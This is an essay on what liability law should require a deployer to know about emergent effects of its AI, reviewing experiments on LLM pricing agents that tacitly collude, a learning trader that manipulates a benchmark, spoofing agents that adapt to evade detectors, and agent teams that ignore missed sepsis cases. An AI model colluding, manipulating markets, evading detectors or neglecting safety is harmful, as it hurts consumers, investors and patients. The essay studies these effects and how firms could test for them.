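# What a deployer should be required to know about the emergent effects of its AI

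## Outcomes nobody intended and the four standards of fault

Most laws that hold a firm liable for harm take into account what the firm knew or failed to find out. A company commits securities fraud only if its people meant to deceive investors or, in most US courts, were reckless about it. A haulage company, by contrast, pays for a crash if its driver merely failed to look. A knowledge standard is the state of mind, or the lack of care in finding out, that a law requires before it holds someone liable.

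Legislators and judges developed these standards for human decisions, and the standards fit poorly now that firms leave many decisions to AI systems. Someone at a firm gives a system a lawful goal, such as higher profit, and the system finds a way to reach it that causes harm nobody at the firm chose and, quite often, nobody there noticed.

Scholars disagree about how useful the concept of intent is in such a case. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, concedes that hardly anyone intends the harmful output, but points out that people did choose the system's goal, its training data and the setting in which it runs, so a court can trace responsibility through those choices. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that today's programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention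 might immunise anyone who uses one. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. None of them proposes suing the software. English law seems to be heading the same way. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, reports that the draft starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality. The claim must therefore be brought against a person or a company, and the court has to ask what that defendant knew.

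The company will often be the deployer, meaning a firm that uses an AI system in its own business, whether or not it built the system. (A developer builds or trains an AI system that others use.) In Hilbert's account, the deployer chooses the audience, the instructions and which safeguards to use, if any.

### Three test cases

Two petrol retailers serve the same town. Each tells a pricing agent, a program that sets prices by itself, to maximise long-run profit. The firms have no contact with each other, yet prices settle well above the competitive level, largely because the agents are told to consider the long run. Suppose each station earns €1,000 a day while both charge a high price. A station that undercuts earns €1,500 that day, but from the next day the rival matches the cut and both earn €600. The cut brings in an extra €500 once and costs €400 on every later day, so within two days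 the station is worse off. An agent that has learned to expect the rival's response will therefore keep the price high if it counts the whole year's profit, though it would cut the price if it counted only today's. Economists call this tacit collusion, which means that sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another, without any agreement. Prices above the competitive level are called supracompetitive, and antitrust law protects the rivalry between sellers that would normally bring them down.

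An investment fund tells a trading agent to raise the fund's total profit. Some of the fund's contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price that a publisher calculates from recent trades. The agent learns to trade at a loss to move the benchmark. It might lose $200,000 on the trades and gain $1 million on the contracts. A human trader who did this on purpose would be manipulating the market, but nobody at the fund thought of the strategy. Securities law protects investors, who rely on honest disclosure and unrigged prices.

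A company runs a health chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. Each conversation looks safe, even to a doctor who reads it, but the chatbot leads one user in 20,000 to postpone urgent care. With 2 million users, that makes 100 people. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 5% chance of including at least one such user, and the company would need roughly 60,000 users for a 95% chance. Even then, the company couldn't recognize the effect from a single case, because the transcript would look safe and some people delay care without using a chatbot. It could detect the effect only from aggregate data on what large numbers of users did after their conversations.

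Rates this small matter in practice because a product can have hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Hilbert multiplies that by 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. This figure includes everyone who shows signs, whatever the cause, so it doesn't measure harm the product caused.

### What makes an effect emergent

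All three cases involve an emergent effect, meaning an outcome of an AI system's operation that nobody at the deployer intended and that arises from learning, scale or interaction with other systems and people. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes emergent behaviour more narrowly, as behaviour that depends on how a system's elements interact rather than on the elements themselves. The petrol retailers fit that description well, but the health assistant fits less well because its harm comes mainly from the number of people who use it.

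An emergent effect differs from a malfunction. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's design. Geistfeld explains that it extends the same logic to malfunctions. A pricing agent that misreads a decimal point and sells petrol at a tenth of its cost has malfunctioned. The two agents in the test case are doing what their owners asked, and doing it well, so an engineer who checks whether they work as designed will find that they do.

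In misuse, by contrast, someone outside the firm has a bad purpose. For instance, a user might coax the health assistant into explaining how to poison a relative. The legal scholar Noam Kolt lists misuse and systemic risk as separate gaps in AI regulation.

Emergent effects are also confused with "emergent abilities", which are skills that appear, often to the developers' surprise, as a model grows or trains for longer. Kolt mentions a model that went from failing logic and maths questions to near-perfect accuracy simply because its training continued. Such an ability belongs to the model and exists before any firm deploys it, whereas an emergent effect happens to people or markets. Emergent abilities may contribute to emergent effects but aren't required for them, since quite simple pricing programs have arrived at high prices in experiments.

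Many emergent effects involve a system-level risk, one that shows only across many users, firms or systems and not in any single decision. The health assistant's risk shows only across users. The retailers' risk shows only across firms, since neither station's price on a given day is wrong by itself. The fund is a less clear case, because one employee could see the pattern by comparing the loss-making trades with the benchmark contracts in the fund's own records. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, find that when several AI agents interact, liability problems arise that have no equivalent for a single agent. Kolt adds that organisations that build AI systems don't pay for harm that is spread thinly over society. The same is largely true of deployers, since a hundred patients scattered across a country are unlikely to find one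 another, let alone sue.

### From intent to strict liability

Most cases fall under one of four standards: intent, recklessness, negligence or strict liability. Each requires a claimant to prove less about the deployer than the one before. Criminal law divides the scale a little differently. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many US states have drawn on, lists purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, combines purpose and knowledge as intent and adds strict liability after negligence.

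Intent means acting to bring about an outcome or, on wider definitions, acting while knowing that the outcome is practically certain. In *Borden v. United States*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a person acts with purpose when he "consciously desires" a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that it is "practically certain to follow" (American Law Institute, *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, 2021). Her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, illustrates purpose with a driver who aims his car at a neighbour he hates, and knowledge with a driver fleeing a crime who sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps going, though he would have preferred a clear road.

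Even under the wider definition, US tort law generally wouldn't treat the health assistant's deployer as intending harm. A deployer that has measured the rate of one in 20,000 is practically certain that some of its 2 million users will come to harm, but it can't say which. The law generally limits the certainty test to harm to a particular person or a small group, because otherwise every car maker would be considered to intend road deaths.

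A court looking for evidence of intent can also examine the goal people gave the system. *Operational Agency* (2026) says that a reward function that rewards getting round copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. The paper contrasts this with a broad goal, such as maximising user engagement regardless of the consequences, which points towards recklessness or negligence if the system foreseeably produces harmful content. The instructions in the three test cases are even broader and more innocent.

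Recklessness means being aware of a serious and unjustified risk and going ahead anyway. Rapp, in *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, calls it one of the most poorly understood concepts in tort law and complains that judges have failed for two hundred years to define it clearly. The main uncertainty is whether the defendant must actually have known of the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this question in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, alleged that another inmate had beaten and raped her after officials moved her to a more dangerous prison. The Court held that an official is liable only if he knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it; it is not enough that he should have known. A jury may infer that he knew because the risk was obvious, but an official who proves that he missed even an obvious risk is not liable. Under an objective standard of recklessness,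 the obviousness of the risk would be enough to make him liable. *Farmer* concerned the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and other fields of law have made their own choice between the two standards.

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would have taken. In criminal law, according to SCOTUSblog's summary of Kagan's account, a person is negligent if they should have been aware of a substantial risk but were not, and the lapse was gross. Civil courts generally require only an ordinary lapse. Honest ignorance is no defence if reasonable care would have corrected it. Gabison and Xian describe two forms of negligence relevant to anyone who delegates work: choosing an agent without proper checks and failing to supervise it afterwards.

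Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm regardless of what it knew or how much care it took, so the claimant does not have to prove any state of mind. Erdélyi and Erdélyi maintain, however, that the defendant must still have been able to foresee at least the type of harm. In product liability, the claimant also normally has to prove a defect. For design defects, this can require an inquiry that, according to Gabison and Xian, resembles negligence.

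Under any of the four standards, a patient who sues the health assistant's deployer over a late diagnosis must show that the assistant caused the delay and that the delay did harm. The standard determines what else the patient must prove.

| Standard | What the patient must also prove |
| --- | --- |
| Intent | Staff wanted users to put off care, or were practically certain that this patient would |
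| Recklessness | Someone at the firm saw a serious risk of delayed care and the firm went ahead anyway; under an objective test, the risk was too obvious to miss |
| Negligence | A reasonable firm would have tested, monitored or warned more than this one did |
| Strict liability | The assistant was defective |

Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human being, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people behind an AI system behaved reasonably. They argue that these higher standards exist to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of innocent conduct, and that a program has no liberty to protect and nothing to fear. This seems right about the program but is less convincing about the deployer, which does have something to fear and may give up a useful system because of it.

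### Actual and constructive knowledge

A deployer's actual knowledge is what its people knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats the deployer as knowing because a reasonable firm would have found it out. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the two in a pensions dispute, *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee et al. v. Sulyma* (2020). A former Intel employee sued over how the company's retirement plans had invested his money. A statute gave him six years to sue, but only three from the day he had "actual knowledge" of the alleged breach. The plans' administrators had put the relevant disclosures on a website that he visited many times, but he testified that he didn't remember reading them. The Court decided unanimously that a person who is not aware of a fact lacks actual knowledge of it "however close at hand the fact might be".

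Similarly, a deployer that has never opened its logs has no actual knowledge of what they contain, but it may well have constructive knowledge if a reasonable firm would have read them.

Roughly, intent and subjective recklessness require actual knowledge, negligence can rest on constructive knowledge, and strict liability requires neither. Two doctrines blur the line between actual and constructive knowledge. One is wilful blindness: believing that a fact probably exists and deliberately avoiding confirmation. In *Sulyma* the Court left parties free to argue that wilful blindness supports a finding of actual knowledge. The other is the "collective knowledge" doctrine that *Operational Agency* describes, under which a court may combine what several employees knew even if none of them was culpable alone. This could matter a good deal to the fund, where one desk may see the trading losses and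 another the gains on the contracts.

One difficulty with constructive knowledge is deciding how precisely the firm needed to foresee the harm. Hardly anyone could have predicted exactly how two pricing agents would reach a high price, but it was much easier to predict that prices might rise. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability merely because the causal path was novel or obscure, and Hilbert likewise thinks it is enough that the category of output was foreseeable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi, by contrast, argue that some AI systems produce harms that are not foreseeable in the legal sense, and they propose compensating the victims from a fund paid for at least partly by the industry. Both sides may be right about different cases. But the harms in the three test cases are of familiar kinds, and a deployer would have trouble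 arguing that nobody had thought of high prices, a rigged benchmark or a late diagnosis.

### Knowing, finding out and telling

What a deployer must know before it is liable is a separate question from what it must do to find out and what it must tell others. A statute could impose a fine on the health company for failing to monitor outcomes even if no patient was harmed. A court could hold the company strictly liable for an injury even if no rule had required it to monitor anything. If the company did monitor outcomes and found the one in 20,000, it might still have no duty to tell its users, their doctors or a regulator.

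Nor does telling people something guarantee that they know it, as the administrators of Intel's pension plans discovered.

The combination of answers matters more than any one of them. Suppose the law makes the health company liable only if it has actual knowledge, and imposes no duty to monitor. If an analyst there proposes comparing users' outcomes, the comparison could create the evidence a claimant would need. The company's lawyers may well advise against it, and the doctrine of wilful blindness gives them little reason to reconsider unless someone already suspects what the comparison would show.

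## Emergent effects that have been observed, and what a deployer could have found out

Constructive knowledge depends on what a reasonable firm would have discovered, so it matters how hard these effects are to find. Researchers have produced several of them in the laboratory, and their experiments can more or less serve as tests. Some require only the deployer's own system and about a hundred dollars. Others require knowing what system a rival is running, which a single firm usually can't find out.

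### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In a simulated market, each seller set its prices by Q-learning, a method in which a program scores each price it could charge, given the prices all sellers charged in the previous round. After each round, the program updates the score of the price it chose, using the profit it just made and the profit it now expects to make in later rounds. It usually picks the price with the best score and occasionally tries another at random. The programs couldn't communicate, yet prices rose above the competitive level. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Some economists doubt that this is coordination, since programs that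 try too few other prices can also get stuck at a high price by accident.

Such programs learn slowly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained some of their own and, following Calvano's rule, treated learning as finished only when the preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changes its prices every hour would need more than eleven years to play that many rounds. The developer therefore has to train the program in a simulator, and anyone who checks the results will see the high price, provided the simulator includes a second learning program. But the developer may well work for a software vendor rather than the deployer.

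Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Even a careful owner who tests the software for a few months while the rival still sets prices by hand will see nothing unusual. If the rival then buys similar software, margins rise even though the first station has changed nothing. The owner would notice the increase, but margins rise for many reasons, and the owner may not know what software the rival uses.

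### Two language models in one market

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Several airlines, including Delta, have already adopted pricing tools that use generative AI. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests what happens when two sellers each let a language model set their prices.

Their market has two sellers with a unit cost of 1. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

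q₁ = 100 × u(p₁) / (u(p₁) + u(p₂) + 1), where u(p) = exp((2 − p) / 0.25).

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. Under ordinary competition, both sellers charge 1.47 and each earns 22.29 a round, and neither can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 a round from each. The sellers are tempted to undercut each other, as the two petrol stations were. A seller that drops from 1.92 to 1.66 gains roughly 7 once, but loses more than 11 in every later round if the rival competes normally from then on.

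The agents ran on GPT-4. In each round an agent saw its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It didn't see the demand formula, and nobody told it that the rival was a machine. Fish and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise long-run profit but used two versions of the instructions. One added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times, with 300 rounds per run.

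Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. With the second, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69. With the first, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either version whether a lower price usually sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the difference did not arise because the second version gave the agent a useful fact about demand.

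Part of the explanation is that the agents avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set the next price again. Prices rose by 0.039, about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations would be, because it shows that the notes change the price.

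Telling the agents to care less about the future didn't solve the problem. When Fish and colleagues added to the second version that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The problem also persisted with a newer model. When they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first version, prices averaged 1.79.

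A single deployer could have found this out cheaply before launch, using two copies of its own agent and a rough model of demand. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1, and the entire project, including several attempted remedies, cost about $100. The effect was weaker, with 76% of runs ending above the competitive price under the first version of the instructions and only 29% under the second. A retailer that had chosen DeepSeek and the second version would therefore have found little in most runs, and it would have been right not to worry much about that setup.

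Asking the model is even easier, but it doesn't work. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its help with pricing would lead them to collude with other sellers, and they got an assurance that it wouldn't.

### When the sellers' agents differ

In the main experiments of Fish and colleagues, both sellers use the same agent. Keppo and colleagues argue, first from theory, that collusion is fragile once the agents differ. Let D be the profit from undercutting, H the profit from holding the high price, and C the profit once the rival has matched the cut. A seller will hold the high price only if the weight it puts on next period's profit, relative to today's, is at least (D − H)/(D − C). For the petrol stations in the first test case, this threshold is 500/900, or about 0.56. If the rival notices a cut only with probability r, the threshold becomes (D − H)/(D − H + r(H − C)). If the rival notices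 one cut in four, the petrol stations' threshold rises to 0.83. So a high price should be harder to sustain when one seller is impatient or can't see what the other charges.

They tested this in the same two-seller market, mainly with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and then with GPT-5-mini. The competitive price is again 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92.

| The two sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
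| --- | --- | --- |
| Both value future profit | 1.80 | 2.31 |
| One values only current profit | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| One can't see the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 2.09 |
| Both value only current profit | 1.47 | 1.05 |

The DeepSeek column supports the theory. The GPT-5-mini column supports it only in direction, because the mismatched pairs still charged more than a monopolist would. "Fragile" is a generous word for that. (Keppo and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini only five times per condition, against ten for DeepSeek.)

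They also report that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Three DeepSeek agents charged an average price of 2.00, four averaged 1.63 and five ended at about 1.51, which they describe as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price. But they measure all three against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers join. Lee, who uses the same demand formula, puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, so the four agents' price was about 23% above it. For five sellers the formula gives about 1.31, so their price was roughly 15% above it. Adding sellers after the third does seem to help, but not as much as they report.

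Lee's own experiment is the most direct test of mixed markets. Four sellers used the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in eleven combinations with 20 runs each. Lee scores profits so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Four Claude agents scored 0.79, four Gemini agents 0.72 and four DeepSeek agents 0.24. Four GPT agents scored −0.15 because their prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that customers left, and not because they competed fiercely.

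Mixing the models made no reliable difference overall. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the uniform ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A market of two Gemini agents and two Claude agents scored 0.92, higher than the markets that used either model alone. The market with one agent from each vendor scored 0.02. Lee treats this drop as significant, but it isn't after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

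Lee and Keppo seem to contradict each other because they changed different things. Keppo and colleagues gave the agents different goals or data, while Lee kept the goal and data the same for every agent and changed only the vendor. When Keppo and colleagues did something similar, pairing their model with a smaller one from the same family, the price barely moved (1.78 instead of 1.80). Together, the papers suggest that customers get little protection from a rival that only uses a different brand of model, but some from a rival with a shorter horizon or worse data.

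*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer and theory predicts prices close to cost. Agents given the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and asked to name one price each round could keep prices high. Agents given a summary of past results and asked for a set of probabilities over possible prices every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price. These are ordinary engineering choices, and a deployer might choose the second design simply to save money on model calls. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing only the model and the prompt isn't enough.

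A deployer can't see the rival's agent, but it can test its own agent against the likely candidates in advance. Lee's experiment took 176,000 model calls. At the list prices Lee gives, the output cost about $36, and the input probably added some tens of dollars. The main expense is staff time and building a believable model of the firm's own customers.

### Forbidding collusion

If wording affects prices this much, the natural remedy is to tell the agent not to collude. The evidence on this is contradictory.

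Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction for GPT-5-mini, and the price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban. Their agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and collusion meant dividing the goods between themselves. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without any rules. The rate fell to 5.6% only when an outside program watched the market for signs of coordination and imposed penalties. In Garra's study, a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some of them above the competitive level.

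The experiments differ in the model, the game and the wording of the ban, so we cannot isolate the cause. In Keppo's results, though, GPT-5-mini charged almost the same price when told not to collude (1.04) as when told to care only about current profit (1.05). The ban may have worked as an instruction to undercut rivals. A retailer would soon abandon an agent that left it no margin, so the ban is not yet a complete remedy.

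Garra had more success with two changes to the market. One deducted expected antitrust damages from the sellers' profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. The other added a third seller that priced at random, and prices fell below the competitive benchmark. A single deployer can't add a competitor to its own market, but it could build expected damages into the profit figure it gives its agent. It could also use the simulation that revealed the problem to test a ban on collusion. Because results on such bans conflict, a firm that writes "do not collude" into a prompt without testing it doesn't know whether the instruction will work.

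### A trading agent and its benchmark

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) describes a case close to the investment fund in the second test case. It simulates a market in which trades determine a benchmark. Most traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. One trader also held contracts whose payout depended on it, and a learning program controlled that trader's orders. The program was rewarded for the combined profit from the trades and the contracts. Like the fund's agent, it learned to accept worse results on its trades to push the benchmark in its favour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this misleads everyone else about market conditions.

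A fund could discover this without help from other firms by running its agent twice in a simulated market, once with the contracts and once without them. If the agent's trades shift in the contracts' favour when it holds them, it is trading to move the benchmark.

Trading firms often check a strategy by replaying it against historical prices, but this would miss the problem. Manipulation works by moving prices, and historical prices can't respond to the agent's orders. The fund needs a simulator in which its own trades move the market, which is harder to build and easier to get wrong.

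This kind of trouble can arise without a benchmark. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) considers agents that profit from the way their own orders shift prices. The agent has to finish with the same holdings it started with, so any profit must come from the trading itself rather than from a bet on the market's direction. Before launch, a firm could test its own agent under the same restriction in a simulated market with no trend. An agent that keeps making money in that test deserves a closer look.

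Spoofing is another example. A spoofer places orders that it means to cancel, so that others misread demand. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023), an agent that pursued profit alone learned to do this. A second agent had a built-in norm against it, based on a program that estimates whether a series of orders looks like spoofing. This agent didn't learn to spoof, and in this setting it still earned about forty times as much as the non-spoofing agents from earlier experiments. But the norm depends on how well the program detects spoofing. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman (2020) in which spoofers adapted to evade better and better detectors, though their spoofing became less effective as they did.

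### Teams of agents

Emergent effects can also arise among agents working for the same firm. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to either a single agent or a team of one project manager and eight coders, both using the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

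Whoever wrote the program had to choose between treating 27 of the 28 test patients with sepsis and staying within the budget. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 of the 100 test patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient, even if the program never treats a healthy person.

The teams made worse choices than the single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. The most capable model didn't have the largest gap on every task. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A firm therefore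 can't infer a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

The main cause in the sepsis task appears to be that no agent took responsibility for the finished program. Agents in teams tested it less often, and those that noticed it was missing patients were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that differences in whether agents tested the program, noticed the problem and tried to fix it account for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This estimate deserves some caution because another Claude model classified the transcripts and already knew each run's outcome. The explanation fits the recommender less well.

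The most reliable fix was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Neither reviews by other agents nor a group chat reliably helped.

Here a deployer can't blame other firms' secrecy, because all the agents are its own. It could run the complete team about 30 times, as Srinivasan and colleagues did for a typical condition, and score the results on patients whose diagnoses it already knows. It would have to test the team it plans to use.

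Tasks get harder when each agent serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups of such agents with one agent that served everybody, in 77 scenarios. In one set of scenarios, an agent at a fully booked clinic had to fit in an urgent patient by moving someone's routine appointment and then rebooking that person. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents succeeded 57% of the time and a single agent 93%. When each patient explained everything in one call, the figures were 93% and 97%.

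Missing information doesn't explain all the failures. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents did about equally well in both conditions, at 70% and 71%, while the single agent reached 85% and 83%. In 80% of the scattered cases where the separate agents failed to get the patient an appointment in time, at least one of them had all the facts by the end. Three extra instructions, mainly to insist on a same-day booking and to finish it before ending the call, raised the separate agents' success rate to 95% across all the clinic scenarios.

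In another set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single agent. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that did anything fell from 66% in groups of 4 to 10% in groups of 16. An organiser who ran a pilot with 4 users would have greatly overestimated the share of agents that would act in a group of 16.

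The clinic could run this kind of test with copies of one model, which is how Paliskara and colleagues did it. The firm behind a single patient's assistant is in a weaker position. It sees a conversation in which its agent offered a later date or a place on a waiting list, which may look as harmless as the health chatbot's transcripts. (Who should run tests that need several firms' agents is a matter for later.)

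### What each test can miss

Simulation catches most of these effects, but a firm can easily run it too few times. Half of Lee's DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price and half well above it, so a retailer that ran the simulation once had an even chance of missing the high prices. In 4 of 20 Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent charged in the first round. A firm would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that common at least once. Simulated customers are also simpler than real ones, as Fish and colleagues admit about their own market. The result applies only to the version of the model tested, so the firm has to repeat the test if the vendor replaces the model.

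A firm can vary the prompt to see how sensitive the agent is to wording, but it can try only a few of the possible wordings. The results from Bichler and colleagues mean that it should also vary the agent's memory and the form of its output, which soon produces too many combinations to test. Testing small changes to the setup the firm intends to use is probably more useful than searching for a wording that is safe everywhere.

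Reading the agents' notes takes little effort and can give useful leads, but notes that show no sign of collusion prove little. Of the 88,419 sentences that Fish and colleagues collected from their agents' plans, only 239 mentioned a price war. Lee's GPT agents produced the highest prices in the experiment but used words like "collude" in 0.1% of their notes.

After launch, a firm can examine real prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical audit based on regret, the extra profit a seller would have made with different prices, given what its rivals actually charged. The auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged, say, 1.92 and works out which other price would have earned the most in those rounds. The auditor repeats this for every price the seller used and averages the gains to get the seller's calibrated regret. The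 audit has to go price by price because, as Bichler and colleagues explain, sellers can keep prices high even when no single fixed price would have earned them more across all rounds.

A competitive seller usually has little calibrated regret. In Fish's market, a seller that charges 1.92 alongside a rival at the same price gives up about 7.4 in profit every round, more than a fifth of what it earns. Either it expects the rival to react or it is bad at setting prices, and the audit doesn't show which. Lee's GPT agents would presumably fail the audit badly, even though they hardly seem to have thought about how their rivals would react.

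The auditor sets a limit for regret. A seller whose regret is below the limit will very probably pass, and one whose regret is at least twice the limit will very probably fail. The audit guarantees nothing about sellers in between. A lower limit requires more data.

Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. In Fish's market, 1.92 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.53 instead of 1, so an auditor who can't rule out that cost has to let the seller pass. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) confirms in experiments that a regulator who knows very little about a seller's costs may fail to detect supracompetitive prices.

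The deployer knows its own costs, so it can run a more precise audit on itself than a regulator can. Both the original audit and the refined version require a record of the probabilities with which the agent chose its prices. The original also requires the agent to give every possible price some chance of being chosen. The agents of Fish and colleagues name one price per round and record no probabilities, so a retailer with a similar agent would have to add some randomness to its pricing and start recording the probabilities before launch.

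## Intent: antitrust law and the missing agreement

Such tests may show a retailer that its agent will keep prices high. If the retailer launches the agent in the United States anyway, it probably hasn't broken the main federal law against price-fixing. That law, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts read all three terms as requiring an agreement between separate firms, and firms that merely react to each other's prices haven't made one.

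The U.S. Supreme Court has described an agreement as a "meeting of minds" and as "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Both phrases describe a state of mind, so the requirement works as a knowledge standard. The firm's people must know of a common plan, intend to follow it and understand that the rival intends to as well. This is separate from knowing that prices will rise. Judge Richard Posner wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price, counting on competitors to do the same, provided it hasn't communicated with them about it.

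Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, separates three stages in which firms communicate, then collude, and then prices rise. He defines collusion as each firm following a strategy that rewards the other for keeping its price high and punishes it for cutting, as the petrol stations' agents do. US law prohibits the communication that leads to collusion, but not the collusion itself or the high prices. Courts look for evidence that tends to rule out independent action, and claims rarely succeed without some sign that the firms communicated. Even without explicit promises, hints that assure each firm of the other's cooperation can be enough.

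Judges tolerate parallel pricing because it is hard to remedy and its cause is hard to prove. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 1988 that it was undesirable but that a workable remedy was close to impossible to devise. A court can't sensibly order a firm to set prices without thinking about how its competitors will react. If one petrol station raises its price by five cents and the station opposite follows within the hour, the wholesale price may have just gone up for both. Or the first station may have been inviting the second to charge more, and the second accepted because it expected the first to back down otherwise. Someone who sees only the two prices can't tell which happened.

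### Harrington's argument, premise by premise

Harrington imagines two managers who each install a self-learning pricing program, neither knowing that the other has done so. After some months, prices and profits rise, and both managers decide to keep the software. He argues that neither firm has violated section 1. Some of his premises hold better than others when the program is a language model that can write to other agents.

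He starts from the rule that collusion is not itself the offence. Language models do not change this rule, because it is a premise about law rather than technology. The Justice Department took much the same view in 2017, when it wrote that firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms are unlikely to be liable, even if the algorithms make it easier for their prices to move together.

Harrington also presumes that the programs send no messages. They have only the information they would have in a competitive market, such as past prices and sales, and they post nothing that could serve as a signal. The agents in the experiments of Fish and colleagues fit this description, but a language-model agent with an email account might not. Gervais and Nay had two agents negotiate a software licence by exchanging messages, and all 100 sessions ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half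 the permitted rounds. The agents also invented budget ceilings that were not in their instructions. Those agents represented a buyer and a seller, who are supposed to reach agreements. But an agent that can negotiate with a supplier can also write to a competitor's agent, and if it did, there would be a written record of the communication that courts look for. On his reading, programs that coordinate through arbitrary messages would not comply with the Sherman Act, whereas programs that coordinate only through their prices would.

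The argument also assumes that the managers can't predict what their programs will do, so they have no mutual understanding that competition will stop, even if each later learns that the other uses a program too. This assumption was more plausible before a retailer could run two copies of its own agent against each other for about a hundred dollars. But the conclusion hardly depends on it, because if both managers foresaw the high prices and never spoke to each other, they would be in the position Posner described. Foresight would help a claimant mainly where there were also messages, by showing what they were for.

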